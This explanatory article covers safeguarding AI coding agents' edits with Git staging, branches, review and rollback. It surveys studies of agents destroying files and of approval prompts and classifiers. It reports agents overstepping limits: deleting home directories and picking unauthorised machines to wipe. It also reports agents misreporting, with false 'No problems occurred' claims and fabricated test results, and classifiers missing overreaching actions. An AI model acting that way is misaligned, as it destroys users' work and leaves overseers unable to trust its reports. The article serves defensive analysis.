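# Reversible staging for code changes made by AI agents: clean repository state, branches, diff review and rollback

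## What does reversible staging of an agent's code changes involve?

Reversible staging means holding an AI coding agent's changes where a person can inspect or discard them before they reach the code that people rely on. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a programming task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. Reversible staging relies largely on version control, which programmers used long before agents existed to record versions of their files and return to earlier ones.

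In reversible staging, "staging" means holding an agent's changes until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and presents a filesystem built to do this. The word has two other meanings in software. Git, the most common version control program, has a "staging area", or index, that lists what the next recorded version will contain. Many companies also run a staging server, a copy of their product on which they try out a release before customers get it.

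### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To act on a computer, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a file to read or a command to run. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or stops.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the Claude Code documentation, gives a small example in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn, the model has the harness run `npm test`, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads `auth.ts` and its test file. In the third, it edits `auth.ts` and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it replies with a sentence of text and no tool call, which ends the loop. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Zhong and colleagues put the upper end at hundreds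 of file operations and shell commands.

When a user or a rule blocks a call, the loop continues. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and according to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Most harnesses run on the user's own machine as ordinary programs that the user starts, so anything they launch has the user's permissions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run "any command you could run", including build tools, Git, package managers and system utilities. By default, the operating system therefore treats file deletions by the agent and the user the same way.

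The harness can draw such a line only for some tools. Zhong and colleagues compared six major harnesses and found two routes to the filesystem in each. One is a set of built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness contains the code for these tools, so it has the exact path before an edit happens and can allow the edit, refuse it or ask the user. It can also copy the old contents first, as Claude Code does. The other route is the shell, the command line through which any installed program can run. For a shell command, the harness has little more than the command's text, such as `npm test`. It cannot determine from that text which files the command will affect, because that depends on the project's scripts, the libraries it uses and the machine's settings.

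Zhong and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard build command for Rust programs, on a project that depends on a malicious library. The library's build script can read the user's private login key and alter the configuration of the user's shell, while the command on the screen looks routine. Even without malice, an agent that may not open a file with the built-in reader can print it with `cat`, a basic shell command, because the rule covers only the reader. Some designers favour agents whose only tool is a shell, which leaves rules on built-in tools with nothing to govern.

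Reversible staging relies heavily on recovery because a harness can't always describe a change in advance. It can do so for an edit made through its own tool, but the reliable way to learn what a shell command changed is to compare the files before and after it runs, which requires a record of their earlier state.

### One edit, from disk to shared copy

Git keeps that record. A repository contains a project's files and their recorded history. Git stores the history in a hidden directory, `.git`, inside the project folder. Files that Git has recorded or is about to record are tracked, and the rest are untracked. Users can also tell Git to ignore files that match certain patterns, usually logs and build output. How far an agent's edit has moved through Git determines how much of it can be undone and who can undo it. The change to `auth.ts` is an example.

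The agent's edit to `auth.ts` begins in the working tree, the files as they now stand on disk. In Git's glossary, a working tree is "clean" when it matches the latest commit on the current branch and "dirty" when it contains uncommitted changes, so the edit makes it dirty. `git status` lists `auth.ts` as modified, and `git diff` shows the lines added and removed. Anyone with access to the machine, including the agent, can discard the edit with `git restore auth.ts`, which puts back the version that Git last stored.

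That command restores only the version Git has stored. If the user spent the morning rewriting `auth.ts` without recording the work in Git, and the agent then overwrote the file, Git could not restore the rewrite because it never had a copy. Git's *Undoing Things* warns that uncommitted work, once lost, "is likely never to be seen again". Git also cannot restore a new file that it has never recorded.

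The command `git add auth.ts` copies the file's current contents into the index. If the agent then edits the file again, the index still holds the earlier version. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* shows that the status report then lists the same file as both ready to commit and not ready. Running `git restore --staged auth.ts` takes the change back out of the index and leaves the file on disk unchanged.

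Adding a file to Git's index also gives weak protection against losing its contents. CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering*, a teaching page on Git, says work is almost always recoverable once it has been committed "or at least" added. But *The Index*, a tutorial on this part of Git, explains that if contents leave the index without being committed, they remain in Git's database as an orphan, which Git later deletes. Until then a user can still find the orphan, but it has no file name, so the user has to open the candidates one by one.

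`git commit` adds the agent's edit to the repository's history. A commit is a snapshot of the tracked files as they are in the index, with a message, an author and a link to the previous commit. Git computes each commit's name, a long string of digits and letters, from its contents, so a commit can't be altered in place. Commands that appear to alter one write a new commit instead. Once the edit is committed, the user can return to the state before it and can later restore the edit.

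The new commit lands on whichever branch the working tree has checked out. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and it moves to each new commit made on it. If the current branch is `agent/fix-auth`, then `main`, the branch that most projects treat as authoritative, stays where it was. The user can then reject the agent's work just by switching back to `main` and deleting `agent/fix-auth`.

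Deleting a branch or moving it back does not immediately delete its commits. Git keeps a local log, the reflog, of where each branch has pointed and which commits the user has checked out. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how to use the reflog to recover lost commits in a repository with five commits. A hard reset moves the branch back to the third commit. The last two no longer appear in the ordinary history because no branch leads to them. Running `git reflog` lists recent moves, including the fifth commit's identifier, `ab1afef`. The command `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` then creates a branch at that commit, which also recovers the fourth because each commit links to its predecessor.

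The reflog has limits that matter when an agent shares the machine. It records branch movements, so it doesn't include edits that were never committed. By default, entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 if the current branch no longer leads to the commit, according to Git's manual page. The reflog is also local, so a colleague's copy of the repository has a different one. Its entries are stored in ordinary files in `.git/logs/`, which any program with the user's permissions can delete. If they are deleted, a slower search with `git fsck`, Git's integrity check, can still find commits that nothing points to, provided that Git's object database survives.

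Git can undo almost any change to committed work, and agents can be good at searching the reflog to do this. Willison concludes in *Using Git with coding agents* that "everything in git can always be undone", so trying things carries little risk, but this is wrong for a dirty working tree. Willison's advice on finding lost code applies only to code that someone has committed or saved with `git stash`, a command that shelves unfinished changes.

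The last step is the push, which copies commits to a remote repository, often on a hosting service such as GitHub, and updates the branch there to include them. Git first checks that the remote branch's latest commit is an ancestor of the new one. The push fails if it isn't, which happens when someone else has pushed in the meantime. A force push skips this check and can discard a colleague's commits, according to adamj.eu's *Git* (2023).

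After a push, the user can no longer take the edit back alone, because other people may have fetched it and built on it, and moving the remote branch doesn't change their copies. Git's *Rewriting History* advises treating pushed work as final unless there is good reason to change it. GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) opens with the case of someone who regrets a push a moment later. The usual remedy is `git revert`, which adds a new commit with the opposite change and leaves the mistake visible in the history.

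Pushing also protects work. Git's introductory chapter describes committed snapshots as very difficult to lose, "especially if you regularly push your database to another repository". If an agent deletes the whole project folder, including `.git`, the remote copy remains. A pushed change is harder to lose and to retract because more than one machine has it. Pushing an agent's commits to a separate branch provides most of the protection without changing `main`.

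### Four permissions under one name

Giving an agent "write access" can mean letting it edit files, commit, push to a shared remote, or change live systems such as a customer database or a running website, and different gatekeepers control these permissions.

The operating system controls which files an agent can edit, based on the account the agent runs under. A commit is stored as a few new files in `.git`, so an account that can edit the project can normally commit to it as well. Allowing edits but not commits requires a restriction in the harness or a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files and networks a command can reach. The remote server controls pushing by checking a key or token. If that credential is stored where the user's own commands find it automatically, the agent can push with the user's full authority. Live systems have their own credentials, but many teams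 have set up their servers to release whatever arrives on `main`, so an agent that can push there can change the product.

Committing is arguably the safest of these four, because it mostly adds to the record. A cautious user who lets an agent edit files but forbids it to commit leaves every intermediate version in the working tree, the one place from which Git cannot recover anything. Permission to run Git at all is broader, since some Git commands discard uncommitted work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code commits when the user asks it to.

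Restoring a snapshot of a project folder does not undo changes to live systems, because the snapshot does not contain data such as the rows of a remote database. Anthropic says Claude Code's automatic snapshots cannot cover databases, outside services or deployments. The remaining option is a compensating action, a new step that offsets an effect nobody can take back. Examples include restoring a database from last night's backup and revoking a leaked key. Zhong and colleagues write that a leaked credential "cannot be unread", and this holds even when the agent only read a file.

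### The four parts of reversible staging

Reversible staging has four parts: a known starting state, a separate place for the agent's edits, review before acceptance, and a tested way to roll back. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a practice guide for work with agents, recommends much the same arrangement in different terms. The guide offers no measurements, but its reasoning shows how the parts depend on one another.

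Reversible staging starts from a known state, which in SE-ML is a project that passes its automated checks and tests and has no uncommitted changes. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether the agent introduced a failure or it was already there. If the user has half-finished edits, the diff under review mixes them with the agent's changes, and rolling back one set discards the other.

An agent can make its changes separately on a branch, in a second working tree attached to the same repository, in a full copy of the project, or in a filesystem layer. These options differ in what they isolate. A branch keeps the agent's commits off `main`, but the edits still land in the user's own working tree, where any program that reads those files gets the new version at once. The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. Git's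 index cannot protect the original files in this way, because the file on disk has already changed by the time an edit reaches the index.

During review, a person compares the result with the starting state and decides what to keep. The value of review depends on keeping the agent's changes separate from the live code until then. If the changes are already live when someone first reads them, review may still be useful, but it happens after they have taken effect.

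Rolling back is harder than it sounds because an agent's edits build on each other. In the SE-ML guide's example, an agent renames a function, updates its 12 callers, adjusts the tests and rewrites the documentation before a bug appears. Returning to the point just after the rename breaks the program, because the 12 callers still use the old name. The useful points to return to are those where the code, tests and documentation are consistent, so the guide recommends a commit after each verified unit of work rather than after each file or each hour. It also recommends practising the rollback occasionally. A user who first tries the restore command after a loss may discover only then that Git was ignoring files they need.

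## How do coding agents destroy work, and how much of it is recovered?

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, in what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. Among the reports that show whether the user could get the data back, 40% describe unrecoverable harm, 29% describe recoveries that took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, and 31% describe harm that was easy to reverse.

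The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues (205), and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

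The 290 reports consist of 158 incidents, where someone confirmed harm; 49 exploits, where someone demonstrated a way to attack; and 83 weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports that don't give the relevant detail. The cause figures cover all 290 reports.

### What happened to the files

Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, at 44% against 39%. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, emptied files or overwrote real data with generated data. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so a user who checks only for missing files will not notice the loss. The remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as API keys and login credentials.

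The harm reached outside the project in 42% of the reports, affecting system files in 15%, the user's own files in 14% and secrets in 13%. One agent installing an MCP server, an add-on that gives a model extra tools, corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. Another tried to supply a missing header file and removed all the compilers and build tools. A project's Git history can't restore these files because it doesn't record them.

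Agents were poor at noticing what they had done. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11% it gave a false account, such as fabricated test results or made-up recovery steps. One agent told its user "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. An agent's closing message is therefore weak evidence that the user's files are intact.

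Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, noticed it later in 10%, and never found out in 8%. They may discover it late when an agent deletes code and the error messages disappear with it, because the deletion looks like a successful repair.

The unrecoverable 40% consists of total losses (23%), such as personal files that had no backup, and partial losses (17%), such as work the user had not yet committed. Zhong and colleagues give `git checkout`, which restores a recorded version of a file, as an example of an easy recovery. In their examples, recovery depended more on whether a second copy existed before the agent started than on what the agent did.

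### Why it happened

Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to the model in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. These add up to 491, so a typical report involves more than one of the three. The narrower causes also overlap.

| Role | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to archive |
| Model | Wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created |
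| Model | Incorrect use of a tool | 27 | Wiped a drive through faulty quotation marks in a command |
| Model | Ignored an instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule and then skipped it |
| Model | Lost an instruction | 28 | Broke a rule that the harness had dropped when it shortened a long session |
| Model | Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading a malicious web page |
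| Harness | Rules that don't cover the shell | 77 | Blocked the built-in delete tool but let the agent run `rm` |
| Harness | Filters that read only the command's text | 52 | Blocked `rm` but let a Python script delete the same file |
| Harness | Unsuitable sandbox | 41 | Blocked a test suite but allowed deletions inside the project |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | Allowed every write in the project, including one that discarded uncommitted work |
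| User | Approved everything automatically | 80 | Switched off all approval prompts |
| User | Approved without useful information | 31 | Allowed `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script would do |

The two instruction failures need different remedies. A better model might stop ignoring rules, but it can't follow a rule that is no longer in the text it receives, so the harness has to keep the rule there.

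Some losses happen after a user turns off a safeguard that got in the way. A Cursor user in the study turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports turning on Full Access, which removes the sandbox, because the sandbox would not let Codex create files without running Python scripts. The user later found about 240 GB missing from a drive.

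### What the reports can't establish

Users can't estimate their risk of losing work from this study, because people chose to post these reports and the researchers had no count of the sessions that ended without harm. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. A harness with more users, or one whose users report faults on GitHub, will have more reports even if it destroys work no more often.

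Self-selection probably distorts the percentages too. Someone who gets a file back with one command has little reason to write about it, so 40% likely overstates the share of all losses that are permanent. The 83% who noticed at once is probably too high as well, since people can't report a loss they haven't discovered. The harness may account for such a large share of the causes partly because people use GitHub issues to complain about software, and partly because the cause counts include the 83 weaknesses that had harmed nobody.

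An agent also did much of the labelling. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. The agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and used the other 190 as initial labels. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. This procedure is reasonable, but public complaints often lack the full session log, which makes it hard to tell whether a model ignored an instruction or had lost it from its context.

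Individual reports can also be wrong about which program caused the damage. In March 2026, a user claimed that Claude Code was resetting a repository every ten minutes, and a developer who investigated disputed the claim. Git's reflog records the reset, its time and the user's name, but any script, editor extension or agent running in the user's account would leave the same kind of entry. To identify the program responsible, someone has to find out which process ran the command.

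In *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user suspected that leftovers from Cursor's sandbox had contributed to the deletion of a workspace used by OMP, a different agent. A reply on Cursor's behalf blamed `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"`, which an OMP worker had run. That command deletes whatever folder the variable `TMPDIR` names, normally a temporary one. According to the reply, Cursor's sandbox never sets that variable and creates its temporary folders elsewhere. Cursor has an interest in this answer, but unlike the user's suspicion, it includes a specific command that others can look for in the logs.

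### Git commands on uncommitted work

Inside a repository, everyday Git commands are enough to destroy work. An agent whose edits have made things worse may try to return to a clean state, and Git has several ways to do it:

- `git reset --hard` makes the index and all tracked files match a commit, which discards every uncommitted edit to those files.
- `git restore .`, or the older `git checkout -- .`, replaces the tracked files in the current folder with the versions in the index.
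- `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders. With `-x` added, it deletes ignored files too, such as a local settings file with passwords in it.

Suppose a user has spent the morning rewriting `auth.ts` and, with the rewrite still uncommitted, asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent edits three other files, more tests fail, and it runs `git reset --hard` to start again. This discards the user's rewrite along with the agent's edits, because Git doesn't record who made an uncommitted edit and the command can't separate them. The agent could have restored its three files by name, but only if it had kept track of which files it had changed and nobody else had edited them.

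Users on Cursor's forum have reported losing uncommitted work, which Zhong and colleagues include among their examples of partial loss. The reflog can't recover this work. The harnesses' default policies also offer it little protection, because Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their built-in tools write anywhere in the project. Codex and OpenCode restrict those tools outside the project, but the user's unfinished work is usually inside it.

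### Several agents in one working tree

Agents that share a working tree can destroy each other's work without running any command that looks destructive. Agents may share one when a harness lets an agent start subagents to work on parts of the task, or when a user opens two sessions in the same folder.

In the simplest case, one agent overwrites another's edit. Agents A and B both read `config.ts`. A adds a setting and saves the file. B, working from the version it read earlier, then saves a complete new version with a different setting, which erases A's change. Both saves succeed, so neither agent receives an error. A harness can refuse an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it, but only when the agent uses the harness's own editing tool. A script that an agent runs through the shell can still overwrite the file.

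Agents in one working tree can also collide through Git, because they share an index and a current branch. If agent A runs `git add -A` and commits, the commit includes agent B's half-finished edits. If A runs `git reset --hard`, B's uncommitted edits to tracked files disappear while B is still working. B may then read the old contents, conclude that its edit failed and make it again, or write code that depends on the lost edits.

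The taxonomy in Zhong and colleagues has no separate category for agents interfering with each other, so the study doesn't show how common this is. The lost version can be hard to recover because it may have existed for only a few seconds between two commits. If an agent wrote it through the editing tool and the harness records the session, the text may survive in that record. Anything a shell command generated probably won't be in the record.

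### The home directories that GPT-5.6 deleted

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models, Codex users reported losing more than project files. According to Slashdot, the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that Sol, the family's flagship model, had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of his Mac's files, and another user reported the loss of a production database a few days later.

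Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026, 16 July). He said the deletions most commonly occurred when the user had enabled full access mode and was running Codex without the sandbox or auto review. In these cases, the model tried to change the `HOME` variable to define a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the actual `HOME` directory.

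`HOME` contains the path of the user's home directory, which holds documents, settings and often the projects themselves. Many programs look there for their settings, so a developer can test one without touching the real settings by pointing `HOME` at an empty temporary folder and deleting that folder afterwards. However, the new value may not last until the cleanup. In a Unix shell, `HOME=/tmp/test npm test` changes the variable for that one command only. If the next command is `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the variable has its usual value again, and the shell deletes the user's home directory. The reported deletions may have followed this sequence or a variant of it, but in either case the cleanup command was meant for a different folder from the one it deleted. The OMP worker's command was of the same type.

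Full access removed the barriers between that command and the files. Codex ordinarily asks before it edits files outside the workspace, according to *Agent approvals & security* in OpenAI's Codex documentation. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes auto review as a further check, designed to detect and block such risky actions. Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" means that deletions may also have happened under other conditions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also called the deletions extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in unprotected mode. Nobody outside the company can check how rare they were without knowing how many sessions ran with full access.

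The error predates GPT-5.6 and is not confined to OpenAI. In December 2025, Willison (2025) published a command that Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, and the fourth is shorthand for the home directory. Zhong and colleagues found a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the home directory instead, because it had not marked the character as part of a name. In the Windows thread on OpenAI's forum, another user reported that Codex, running a model the user called "GPT Codex 5.4", began deleting the whole C: drive when asked to remove unnecessary files from a project. The user estimated the loss at 700 GB.

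OpenAI first responded in July by revising the instructions that Codex gives the model, steering more users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Sottiaux also promised a post-mortem within days. The fuller accounts of the August fixes are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a briefing of 20 August based on reporting by The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI has closed a route by which users could enter full access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous and undated summary, also lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` and further training against destructive behaviour.

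Neither account cites a post-mortem by OpenAI or gives test results for the fixes. Checking the target makes sense for `rm -rf "$HOME"`, because a harness can resolve the variable to a folder before the command runs. This is harder when a Python script builds the path and deletes the files itself, which is the same gap that Zhong and colleagues found in command filters.

Users have continued to complain about destructive commands with later models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames Codex running `gpt-6-sol` for damage to a Linux server, including the software that starts and manages its services, and puts the cost above $10,000. This is one user's unverified account, and the damage may have had another cause.

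### How GPT-5.6 compares with its predecessor

Public reports can't show whether a new model is more destructive than the previous one, because nobody knows how much work each model did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a simulation that avoids this problem by giving two models the same situations.

OpenAI took the opening parts of real coding sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then had both models continue each one. Running the tool calls for real could have changed live systems, so another model simulated their results, with access to the codebase as it stood at the time. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each continuation's final turn from 0 to 4.

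Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system, disguising actions to get around security controls and uploading possibly sensitive data to an unapproved service. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company, but describes the absolute rates as low. It reports no severity 4 behaviour, which must be part of a broader misaligned plan.

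This comparison is better evidence of a change between the two models than complaints are. It doesn't measure the rate of file deletion, because severity 3 covers so much else. OpenAI also warns that its staff use the model differently from its customers. The simulation was imperfect too. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

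OpenAI attributes the increase partly to persistence. At its highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol keeps trying longer than GPT-5.5 did, and instructions that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. In the card, OpenAI also describes a tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. In a separate test of whether models leave a user's own changes alone, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

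One case from the internal monitoring shows both tendencies. A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees, which are extra working directories attached to a Git repository. Git normally blocks the removal of a worktree with uncommitted changes, but the force option overrides this. The agent stopped after the user objected, and it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

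## Does approving each action prevent the damage?

An approval prompt is the harness's request for the user's permission to run one action. It prevents damage only when the user recognises a harmful action and refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people refused 143 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. An automatic classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands.

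The gap may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and the people in the experiment were not protecting their own work. But surveys and usage data also suggest that people approve many actions without reading them closely.

### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt for a shell command shows the command's text, which may not reveal which files the command will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two projects in which the user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the routine command `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one project it deletes `build/`, which `make` then recreates, but in the other it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the repository's history.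 The prompt is the same in both cases, so even a careful reader can't tell them apart without opening the Makefile and any scripts it calls.

The same researchers tested how much this missing information matters. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When a language model reviewed commands after reading the whole conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked the necessary command in 61.8% of the safe twins. The researchers then ran each command in a container they could roll back, and gave the same model a report of what the command had done. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%.

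The approver in this test was a model, but a person at an ordinary approval prompt lacks the same information. Reading more carefully helps when the danger is visible in the command, as in `rm -rf ~/`, but much less when it is in a script that the command runs.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its experiment, Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

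Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone. The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed, blocking 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the other 937 (15%). In this experiment, people added little as a second check. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the classifier.

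Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests after answering many of them. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

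### What developers say about their own habits

Developers report similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, since people may not notice the change or may be reluctant to admit it.

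Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

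Developers who knew of problems with agents didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but the survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or they were already more careful.

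### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan of its proposed changes before it edits anything. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate for prompts doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Other usage figures are stronger evidence of it. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

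Anthropic doesn't test why people push back on plans, so any explanation is interpretation. A plan describes the work in terms of the task, which the user knows well. To judge a command, the user has to work out its effects, perhaps from a script they have never read. The user also reviews a plan once, before the work begins, whereas prompts may interrupt the work dozens of times.

Rejecting a plan also lets the user turn down a whole approach rather than a single action. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

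Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan is to keep planning and say what should change, so many of the 39% may be ordinary revisions by users who wanted a different design. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that reviewing plans prevents 13 times as much damage. Users can also approve a plan that includes the step "run the build" without knowing that the build deletes the source code. But reviewing a plan lets them correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

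### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses the classifier, replaces most approval prompts with automatic decisions. Anthropic released it in March 2026 and made it the default on its individual and Team plans in August. According to *permission modes* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, it is now the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Users can still choose manual mode, which requires approval before most edits and commands.

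Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- **Reading and pre-approved actions.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run freely. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python script.
- **Edits inside the project.** The agent can create and change files in the project folder without a prompt or a classifier check.
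- **Everything else.** The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the tools' output so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the decision. The classifier can assess a script that the agent writes, because the script appears in the tool calls, but it may see only the command that starts a script already in the project, as a person does when approving `make clean && make`.

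Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden damage, and 62.7% ended in harm. They used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure how Anthropic's own models perform, but it shows that the design can fail when the danger isn't apparent from either the request or the command.

In auto mode, Anthropic lets project edits skip the classifier because they are "reviewable via version control". This holds only for work that the user has committed before the agent starts. If the user has an uncommitted rewrite of `auth.ts`, the agent's editing tool could overwrite it without a check. Version control couldn't restore that work, though Claude Code's own snapshots might.

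Some files inside the project are exceptions. Auto mode sends edits to the classifier if they change anything in Anthropic's list of protected paths, which includes `.git` and several configuration files.

Anthropic has since added a check for commands that could discard uncommitted work. Before a command such as `git reset --hard` or `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. The classifier's default rules also block `git reset --hard`, `git restore .` and `git clean -fd`.

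These measures don't help with the rewrite of `auth.ts`, because an ordinary edit never reaches the classifier. They may not protect ignored files either, since `git status` omits them by default. Anthropic hasn't published a test of how much work the check saves.

The default rules have also become more permissive about pushing. In March, they blocked direct pushes to `main`. According to the current documentation, auto mode lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the default branch. Exceptions include secrets and non-default branches whose names mark them as deployment targets. Teams that deploy whatever reaches `main` need a separate control.

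### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls, or roughly 40. A false block usually matters little, because the agent can try something else.

The classifier did worse on 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. It allowed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly range from about 9% to 30%.

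In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. A stricter classifier would miss fewer harmful actions but interrupt users more often. The first of the current classifier's two stages, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which removes most of the false blocks but lets more harmful actions through.

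The drop in miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show that the classifier improved. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March actions came from agents overreaching during real work, which is harder to recognise. The March test also can't be used to compare the classifier with people, since some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had already caught and refused them.

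### How far the comparison carries over

The August experiment is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands. The 13.6% is less reliable as an estimate of how often developers would catch one in their own projects. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and developers whose machine holds their only copy of something might read more closely. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

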